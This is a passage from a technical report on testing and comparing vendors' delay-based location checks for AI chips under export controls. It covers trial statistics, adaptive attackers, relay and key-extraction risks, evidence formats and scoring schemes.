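An evaluator should produce a table like this for each attack and distance. The results are easier to compare if the evaluator first fixes the false rejection rate, for example at one in 1,000, and then reads off the false acceptance rate at that cut-off. The most prominent published figure should be the false acceptance rate for the most successful attack within the budget. Averaging it with the rates for six weaker attacks would make the check look safer than it is, because a smuggler would use only the best attack.

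### How many trials are enough

Suppose the true false acceptance rate is *p*. The chance of seeing no false acceptances in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Independent trials, none falsely accepted | Highest false acceptance rate at 95% confidence |
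|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One false acceptance in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. That may be acceptable for a claim about rates, but the evaluator should first try to reproduce the false acceptance, because an attack that succeeds every time on one route is a serious flaw even if it fails on every other route.

The calculation works only if the trials are independent, and repeated pings over one route are not. If a relay happens to have a fast connection to one landmark, 300 pings over that connection will all be faster, but they will show very little about any other connection.

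In the CPV experiment, Abdou and colleagues took about 13.3 million delay measurements, but from only 80 machines. After they excluded honest clients close to the edge of a triangle, the error rates levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, and continuing to 600 rounds made little difference. Some of the remaining false rejections came from three machines that had unusually long delays for unknown reasons, and more pings could not correct errors specific to particular machines.

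The same problem probably affects the confidence interval for GPU fingerprints. Tee and Happel give a range of 98.5% to 100% for their perfect score. A range that narrow requires about 240 independent trials, but they had only 24 GPUs. If all the runs on one GPU tended to succeed or fail together, the range would start at about 86%.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the evaluator runs *n* trials in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, the effective number of trials is

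*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose the evaluator runs 300 trials as 30 on each of ten routes, with no false acceptances.

| Correlation within a route | Effective trials | Highest false acceptance rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from trials that all failed, because their results don't vary. Trials at shorter distances, where some displaced chips pass, can give a rough estimate. Without that estimate, it is safer to count each route as a single trial.

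Different routes may share a cable or provider, so the 300 combinations of twenty sites, three providers at each site and five landmarks count as fewer than 300 independent trials. Testing every attack at every distance this thoroughly would be very expensive. A practical compromise is to do most of the testing on the bench, then run field trials just beyond the claimed distance, using the attack that did best. If 59 independent routes produced no false acceptances, the evaluator could claim a false acceptance rate below 5%.

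A smuggler can also choose the route. If 1% of possible routes let a displaced chip pass, a smuggler who tries 100 at random has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it for every chip. The evaluator should publish the fastest reply from a displaced chip and how much it missed the cut-off by. If the cut-off is 2 ms and the fastest such reply took 2.1 ms, a perfect score is not very reassuring.

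### Testers who learn from failure

A fixed list of attacks soon becomes too easy, because a vendor can tune its system to stop those attacks, while real smugglers would adapt. Tee and Happel expect that showing their fingerprint is secure would take several rounds of attack and redesign, and they think inside knowledge of how GPUs work would help a great deal.

The test should have two phases. In the first, the tester knows the design, the cut-offs and the landmarks, sees the result of every check and can change the attack at any time. In the second, the tester and the vendor both stop making changes, and the evaluator runs the scored trials at new sites. The 1% limit from 300 trials applies only to the second phase, because a tester who fails 300 times while still learning may succeed on the next attempt.

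The vendor also has to set its cut-off before the scored phase, which CPV and BFT-PoLoc did not do. Rajaraman and colleagues also fitted their cut-offs to the replies they later scored. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the vendor half of the honest sites for calibration and keeping the other half for scoring. Splitting the pings from each site would not be enough, because both halves would share the same routes. If the vendor changes the system after a failure, the trial count should restart at zero.

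The evaluator should keep some landmarks hidden from the tester until the scored phase. An attack that adds different delays for different landmarks depends on knowing where they are, so it may work against the known landmarks and fail against the hidden ones. The gap between the scores for known and hidden landmarks shows how much the system depends on keeping their locations secret.

The landmarks will not stay secret for long in practice, because a chip's owner can see which addresses the chip exchanges messages with. The main result should therefore be the score when the attacker knows the landmarks. For a nearness test with a time limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, the false acceptance rate should be about the same whether or not the attacker knows them. If it isn't, the evaluator should look for a mistake in the landmark positions or the timing code.

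Challenges should arrive at random times, as they did in the Texas A&M simulation, so that the tester can't prepare a fast connection for a few seconds and use a cheaper one for the rest of the day. Random timing also stops the results from depending on one favourable point in a network's transmission cycle.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the routes, software and settings that the evaluator tested, and these can change. An internet provider may open a more direct cable, or a vendor may update the firmware and change the signing time. If the time limit is based on the speed of light in a vacuum, a new route can cause false rejections but no new false acceptances. A calibrated limit can allow new false acceptances as soon as a faster route opens.

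Rajaraman and colleagues estimated that their low-latency service, which uses 0.25 ms time slots, left 260 km of hidden distance. With 1 ms slots, the estimate rose to 973 km. The carrier controls the slot length, so the verifier would need to know whenever it changes.

They also simulated putting 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier and the mobile network. The cut-off had to rise from 5.72 ms to 15.95 ms, but the slack barely changed, because the fibre delayed honest and relayed replies equally. If the route later became 1,000 km shorter and the verifier kept the old cut-off, an attacker would gain about 10 ms, enough for another 1,000 km of fibre.

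The verifier could watch for changes in network delay by keeping a few reference chips at inspected sites. IAPS suggests that a sudden change in a chip's usual delay could mean someone has moved it, but a change in the data centre's connection could have the same effect. If the delay to a reference chip in the same city changes at the same time, the network route has probably changed, and the evaluator should repeat the field trials there. If only the customer's chip changes, someone should visit the customer.

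Testers should repeat the fibre bench test after firmware updates. Each run might take a day or two once the equipment exists. The adaptive test is much more expensive, so it may be realistic to run it once a year, and again whenever researchers publish a new way to extract keys or shorten delays.

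## Comparing vendors that build the check differently

Suppose two vendors run such a test on their chips. One reports that no chip more than 50 km away passed, and the other reports 500 km. A buyer can't tell from these figures whether the first vendor has the better check, because it may instead have used closer landmarks, timed a different component, or left chips that didn't respond out of the count.

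### What each design leaves open to attack

| Design choice | Option | What an attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Component that signs the reply | AI chip | The path to the chip, and how fast the chip signs |
| | Management controller or network card | Where the AI chip is, by moving it to another server |
| | Host processor | Where the AI chip is, and the software that replies |
| Who keeps the clock | Landmark | The delay before the reply |
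| | Chip or host | The delay, the clock's speed and possibly the recorded times |
| Who owns the landmarks | Vendor | One company's servers, staff and location records |
| | Shared network | Servers that every vendor relies on |
| How often checks run | Only at start-up | The network path, for the few seconds that matter |
| | At random times | The path, but the attacker has to maintain it |
| What happens to a silent chip | Nothing | Whether any check takes place |
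| | Permission to run expires | How long the chip runs unchecked |

A timed signature shows the location of the component that made it. A server's management controller is a small separate computer that administrators use to run the machine remotely. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends collecting evidence through this controller when the verifier doesn't trust the host's operating system. It warns that the verifier then depends on the controller and its network instead.

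An owner could also take out the AI chips and sell them while the server keeps answering the landmarks, because the controller is part of the server. A network card has the same weakness, and it would probably give the fastest and steadiest replies, since the message never has to enter the host. The vendor with the best timing figures might therefore have the check that gives the weakest evidence of the AI chip's location. Every comparison should include a trial in which the tester moves only the AI chip and leaves everything else at the permitted site.

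If the landmark measures the delay, the verifier still has to trust the landmark. Card payments have a similar problem, because the shop's card reader does the timing and the bank relies on the result. *Making contactless EMV robust against rogue readers colluding with relay attackers* (Chothia, Boureanu and Chen, 2019) proposed putting a security chip in the reader, so that the bank could trust the measured time even if the shop was cheating. A landmark in a building that the AI chip's owner controls would need similar protection.

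Two honest landmarks can also time the same reply differently. In *Practical EMV relay protection*, Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022) timed contactless cards both with a device that listened to the radio signals and with the software that ran the card reader. The software's times were about 17 ms longer because of how the reader's chip handled the messages. At the speed of light in a vacuum, an extra 17 ms of round-trip time corresponds to 2,550 km of distance. If one vendor's landmarks record the time at the network card and another's record it in software, the resulting difference could easily exceed any difference between the chips.

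### Checks per month and silent chips

A vendor that checks more often has more chances to catch a displaced chip, but also more chances to wrongly fail one that hasn't moved. Suppose a daily check catches a displaced chip 10% of the time and a monthly check catches it 90% of the time. If the daily results are independent, the daily check misses the chip for a whole 30-day month only 4% of the time, compared with 10% for the monthly check. But a relay that beats the daily check on one route will probably beat it every day, in which case the results aren't independent.

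The same false rejection rate per check also affects more honest chips when checks are more frequent. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 3% of honest chips would fail at least once in 30 days of daily checks, compared with 51% if the checks were hourly. Real failures cluster, so fewer chips would be affected, but vendors' rates still need to be compared over the same period. To limit the share of honest chips that fail in a month to 1%, an hourly check could reject only about one honest reply in 72,000, which might require a looser cut-off.

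Blocking the messages is the easiest attack. The IAPS proposal would require owners to report when a chip goes offline because of events such as resale or decommissioning. That would give the verifier a record to check, but a smuggler could file a false report. Some chips in legitimate use will also fail to respond because their data centre is deliberately cut off from outside networks. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how a location check could work there.

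Krishnan and colleagues suggest a lease for machines with unreliable connections. A successful check stays valid for a set period, and the machine has to pass again when it reconnects. If an AI chip stopped running when its lease expired, a smuggler who moved it without a working spoof could use it for at most the rest of the lease. A 30-day lease and two days of shipping would leave up to 28 days of use. If the chip keeps running after that, the limit depends on how soon an investigator visits. The trial in which a chip stops replying should therefore also record how long each vendor's chip keeps working.

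An owner might also claim that a chip is too old to take part. In the payment protocol that Radu and colleagues propose, the card signs a statement that it supports relay protection, so an attacker can't make a new card look like an older one. A location scheme that exempts older chips would need the same safeguard. The vendor's sales records could also be used to check the chip's model.

### Comparing by outcome

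An evaluator can compare vendors without comparing their designs by measuring how far a tester can move each vendor's chip without detection. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should put both vendors' chips in the same rack, on the same internet connection, and time them from the same landmark machines. The checks should alternate between vendors every few seconds so that congestion affects both about equally.

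The evaluator then adjusts each vendor's cut-off until both have the same false rejection rate over the same period, for example 1% of honest chips per month, and runs the same attacks on both with the same budget and time. The main result for each attack is the largest displacement that escapes detection within that period.

Each attack used in the comparison needs an exact definition. According to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), most researchers use "relay attack" and "mafia fraud" interchangeably, but some reserve "relay attack" for an attacker who forwards messages without changing them. If one vendor's check were tested against that attacker and the other's against one who could also alter messages, the first vendor would have an easier test.

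Some vendors' checks will produce a position estimate instead of a pass or a fail. The evaluator can count an estimate as a pass only if the whole estimated area lies outside the forbidden territory. Under that rule, a precise but wrong estimate counts as a false acceptance, and a vague one usually counts as a fail.

This method can also handle a check that uses no landmarks. Mark Tehranipoor, co-founder of the chip-security company Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a system in which machines regularly contact their neighbours. The system can detect whether the machines are still together, but not where they are. If a tester moved one machine, the others should detect the change. If the tester moved the whole group, by Tehranipoor's account the system would detect nothing wrong. The largest undetected displacement would therefore be very small for a single stolen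 chip but unlimited for a smuggler who moves a whole cluster. The comparison should include both results, though the second matters more when a shell company buys the entire cluster.

### A worked example with two vendors

Two hypothetical vendors show how processing time affects the result. Vendor A allows 0.40 ms for the chip and host to produce a reply, but an attacker who tunes the machine can produce one in 0.25 ms. Vendor B allows 26 ms, and an attacker can reply in 14 ms.

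By the timing-slack formula, the 0.15 ms an attacker saves on Vendor A's check can hide up to 22.5 km of distance at the vacuum speed of light. The 12 ms saved on Vendor B's check can hide up to 1,800 km.

The verifier needs the difference in milliseconds. As percentages, the two vendors look fairly similar, since A's attacker saves 38% of the allowance and B's saves 46%. The problem with B is how much its chips' response time can vary, not how slow they are. If they always took between 14 and 14.15 ms, however hard anyone tuned them, B could hide no more distance than A.

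These figures cover only the slack from processing, so they would exaggerate A's relative advantage if congestion forced both vendors to allow extra time for the network. With another 1 ms allowed, the hidden distances would be 172.5 km for A and 1,950 km for B, and B's would be about 11 times A's instead of 80 times.

The verifier could instead set a cut-off that stops every attacker without a key, by allowing only the attacker's fastest processing time. Honest chips that need the full allowance could then fail the check. The table shows how far one of these chips could be from the landmark and still pass, ignoring congestion and using the same vacuum-speed limit and ordinary traffic speed of 93.5 km per millisecond as before.

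| Landmark and territory to rule out | Vendor A's reach | Vendor B's reach |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, China | 4,400 km | 3,800 km |
| Tokyo, China | 330 km | none |
| Gdansk, Kaliningrad | 24 km | none |

In Brazil the two vendors are close, and a regulator might reasonably accept either. Around Tokyo, only A's check works.

### How a weak key reverses the ranking

Now suppose, again with invented prices, that a laboratory can extract A's signing key from ordinary firmware for $500 per chip. B keeps its key in a hardened module that costs $100,000 per chip to break.

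Extracting A's key would cost far less than an AI chip, and extracting B's would cost more than one, so a smuggler would probably pay only for A's. With A's key on a proxy beside the landmark, the real chip can be anywhere, and the 22.5 km figure no longer applies to A. With B, the smuggler can still only use a relay.

| Attacker | Vendor A: distance hidden | Vendor B: distance hidden |
|---|---|---|
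| Has no key | 22.5 km | 1,800 km |
| Has the key | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Cost of each key | $500 | $100,000 |

B now has the better check in São Paulo, because it can rule out that a chip is in China even if a smuggler uses a relay, and its key is too expensive to copy. Neither check is good enough in Tokyo. A smuggler can copy A's key, and B has to either fail chips that really are in Tokyo or pass chips that are in China.

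The two vendors also need different fixes. B might be able to steady its processing time with a firmware update, perhaps by answering with a protected session key. A may have to redesign its hardware, which wouldn't help the chips it has already sold. For these reasons, a vendor should report the hidden distance separately from the cost of extracting a key.

### Contactless cards of different speeds

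Mastercard's relay protection protocol for payment cards already allows for devices of different speeds. As Radu and colleagues describe it, the protocol gives each card its own time limit. The card sends the reader the shortest and longest times it should need to process a challenge, along with an estimate of the round-trip time, and signs these figures. The reader sends a random number and times the reply. If the reply takes longer than the card's maximum three times in a row, the reader refuses the payment as a possible relay.

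Chip vendors could do something similar and sign a minimum and maximum processing time for each chip model, so the verifier wouldn't have to apply one allowance to every chip. But a slow or variable device still gives an attacker more time to work with. *NFCGate* (2020), which presents a toolkit for studying contactless systems, warns that cheap phones with slow cryptography might force a higher time limit and weaken this kind of protection.

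Radu and colleagues measured the effect with a test card that supported Mastercard's protocol. They placed it at five angles and six distances from the reader and took 20 measurements in each position. Replies to the second and third challenges took 40 ms on average, with a standard deviation of almost 16 ms. The slowest direct reply to the first challenge took 79.62 ms. When the researchers relayed the first challenge and its reply with simple equipment, three of ten attempts took less time than the slowest direct reply, the fastest finishing in 67.79 ms.

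*Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments* (Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues, 2020) found the same protocol practical for stopping the relays that researchers had demonstrated by then. Radu and colleagues point out that the earlier timing analysis did not vary the card's position. An evaluator who tested one vendor's AI chips only in a quiet laboratory and another's in busy data centres could reach a similarly unfair result.

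The evidence against Mastercard's protocol is limited to one test card and ten relay attempts. Mastercard told the researchers that newer cards would be faster and much harder to relay.

Radu and colleagues also tested a proposal from Visa that didn't use timing. The card would sign a random identifier that it had already sent to the reader by radio, on the assumption that an attacker's phone couldn't imitate the identifier. The researchers defeated the check with a modified phone. The Visa and Mastercard designs have little in common, but testing whether a relay could complete a payment was enough to compare them.

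Timing an earlier, simpler part of the exchange gave much steadier results. The card replied in about 1.1 ms without having to compute anything, and its slowest reply took only 2.36 microseconds longer than its fastest. That much variation in a chip's processing time could hide about 350 metres at the speed of light in a vacuum, compared with 2,400 km for a variation of 16 ms. The researchers therefore proposed a protocol that times a quick exchange of random numbers at this stage and, like Brands and Chaum's, leaves the signing until afterwards.

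Turning a protocol into a standard can take many years. Mastercard's original protocol was in the specifications from 2016, but in 2022 Radu and colleagues knew of no bank card or shop reader that used it. In June 2026, the standards body EMVCo was still collecting comments on draft requirements for it. *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, a project page for the newer protocol, says that Mastercard and EMVCo have accepted it and that work is under way to add it to ISO 14443.

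EMVCo also recognises laboratories that test payment products. The Paypers' *EMVCo publishes specification for contactless and mobile payments* reports that EMVCo will introduce approval testing for its new contactless specification. Location checks on AI chips seem to have no similar system of recognised laboratories. Without one, each vendor can choose its own tester and test conditions.

### Whose landmarks?

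A vendor that runs its own landmarks can start quickly and change the timing protocol without consulting competitors. But it may lose a customer if a check fails, and if it also owns the clocks and the records, an outsider can't easily tell whether it loosened the cut-off for a large buyer.

On a shared network, every vendor would use the same landmark positions and clocks, and an inspector would need to visit each site only once. The vendors could also split the cost. The IAPS proposal suggests that network security companies could help run the landmarks, which would avoid giving one chipmaker a list of its competitors' customers and their addresses.

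Sharing landmarks also means that a corrupted landmark or an outage could affect every vendor's checks at once. The vendors would have to agree on one message format and leave enough room to improve it.

Even if the vendors keep separate landmarks, the evaluator can test each chip twice, once with its own vendor's landmarks and once with a common set. If vendor B's largest undetected displacement falls from 2,000 km to 300 km on the common set, B's landmarks caused most of the problem, and B could fix it without changing the chip. If the figure hardly changes, the cause is probably the chip, its host or the timing protocol. The published ranking should use the vendors' own landmarks, because a smuggler would face those.

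### A common format for evidence

If vendors recorded their checks in the same format, an auditor could rescore all the raw timings with the same speed limit and cut-off. Krishnan and colleagues, at companies including JPMorgan Chase, Intel and Oracle, propose a format for proving that a machine is in an approved place. A security chip signs a single statement covering its identity, the state of the machine's software, the location evidence, a fresh random number and the time. If an attacker combines the location from one machine with the software evidence from another, the signature no longer matches.

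A location reported in this format can still be false because, as Krishnan and colleagues stress, the security chip will sign whatever data it receives. Their public implementation takes the location from a mobile network or a satellite receiver and can fall back on a configuration file, where the operator can enter any location. They leave defences against relays, including tight limits on RTT, to later documents. A vendor could therefore follow the draft exactly and still have a check that is easy to spoof.

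The draft also suggests four levels of trust, which depend mainly on the source of the location. For example, an unauthenticated satellite reading with no other evidence is "Low", while an authenticated one is "High". These levels reflect the kind of evidence a vendor uses, but don't measure how far a tester could move the machine undetected. If the draft added a separate level for delay-based checks, Vendors A and B would both get it.

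Landmark timings would still fit the format. It accepts signed statements from outside sources, and Krishnan and colleagues say it could include measurements from SovCert, a proposed network of landmarks that limits location by delay. They note that SovCert appears to be the work of a single organisation, without broad outside review. For a delay-based check, each record would need at least:

- the landmark's identity and surveyed position, and the point in its system where it reads the clock;
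- every RTT from the check, so that an auditor can see the spread as well as the quickest reply;
- the component that signed the timed reply, and how it protects the key;
- the assumed top speed, the processing allowance and the cut-off;
- the time since the chip last passed.

An auditor also needs to know whether any records are missing. The draft describes an optional chain in which each new record includes a code calculated from the previous ones. If a vendor deletes a failed check from the middle of the chain, the later codes no longer match.

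The draft doesn't settle who should maintain the map used to determine which legal jurisdiction a position falls in. Two vendors could measure the same distance to a chip near a disputed border and reach different verdicts because they used different maps. An evaluator should give both vendors the same map before the test.

The draft is not an official standard, and the June 2026 version expires on 15 December 2026. For now, it is mainly useful as a structure that chip vendors could extend.

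### Grading behaviour instead of design

The US Department of Homeland Security's Resilient PNT Conformance Framework grades positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) equipment, such as satellite receivers, by how it behaves when something disrupts or falsifies its signals. It leaves the design to the manufacturer. The lowest of its four levels requires the equipment to recover after the threat has gone, and the highest requires it to keep working throughout with no loss of performance.

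A similar scale for location checks could start by requiring a system to detect within a month that a chip has stopped responding. The second level could require it to detect every ordinary relay longer than 300 km, and the third to do the same when the relay uses a private fast line and one landmark reports false measurements. The top level could add resistance to key extraction by an attacker spending up to a set amount per chip. Vendors could use whatever hardware they liked, and buyers could understand the result without studying the protocol.

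Vendors A and B show a flaw in this scale. A could reach the third level and fail the fourth because its key is weakly protected. B would fail the second because of its timing slack and get no credit for its key protection, though in Brazil it has the better check. A receiver's ability to keep working under attack can plausibly be ranked on one scale, from recovery to no disruption at all, but timing and key protection are separate defences, and a vendor can be excellent at one and poor at the other. Using a separate scale for each would describe A and B correctly.

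### The argument over a single score

Suppose an evaluator gives Vendor A nine out of ten for timing and two for key protection, and gives Vendor B three and eight. Both average 5.5, but the average doesn't show that a smuggler can defeat A with a $500 key extraction and B with a relay. Nor does it show that B is usable in Brazil, while A is usable nowhere against a smuggler willing to extract keys. Weighting one score more heavily would break the tie, but no measurement can determine which weights are right. A vendor could also raise its average by improving whatever is cheapest to improve, even if smugglers never attack that part.

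Supporters of a single score can reply that somebody has to make a decision. A Commerce Department official must accept or reject a vendor's mechanism, and a customer choosing between two chips may not read a table of attacks and distances. If evaluators don't simplify the results, vendors will, probably by choosing the most flattering number. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* applies decision theory to the same problem of choosing between protocols with different strengths.

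The regulator can set a minimum for each defence and approve a check only if it meets all of them, rather than averaging the results. The timing requirement can depend on the distance to the nearest forbidden border, and the key requirement on the value of the chip. With a minimum extraction cost of, say, $50,000 per chip, the regulator would approve B for São Paulo, reject it for Tokyo and Gdansk, and reject A everywhere until it protected its keys better. The separate results also show the vendor what it has to fix.
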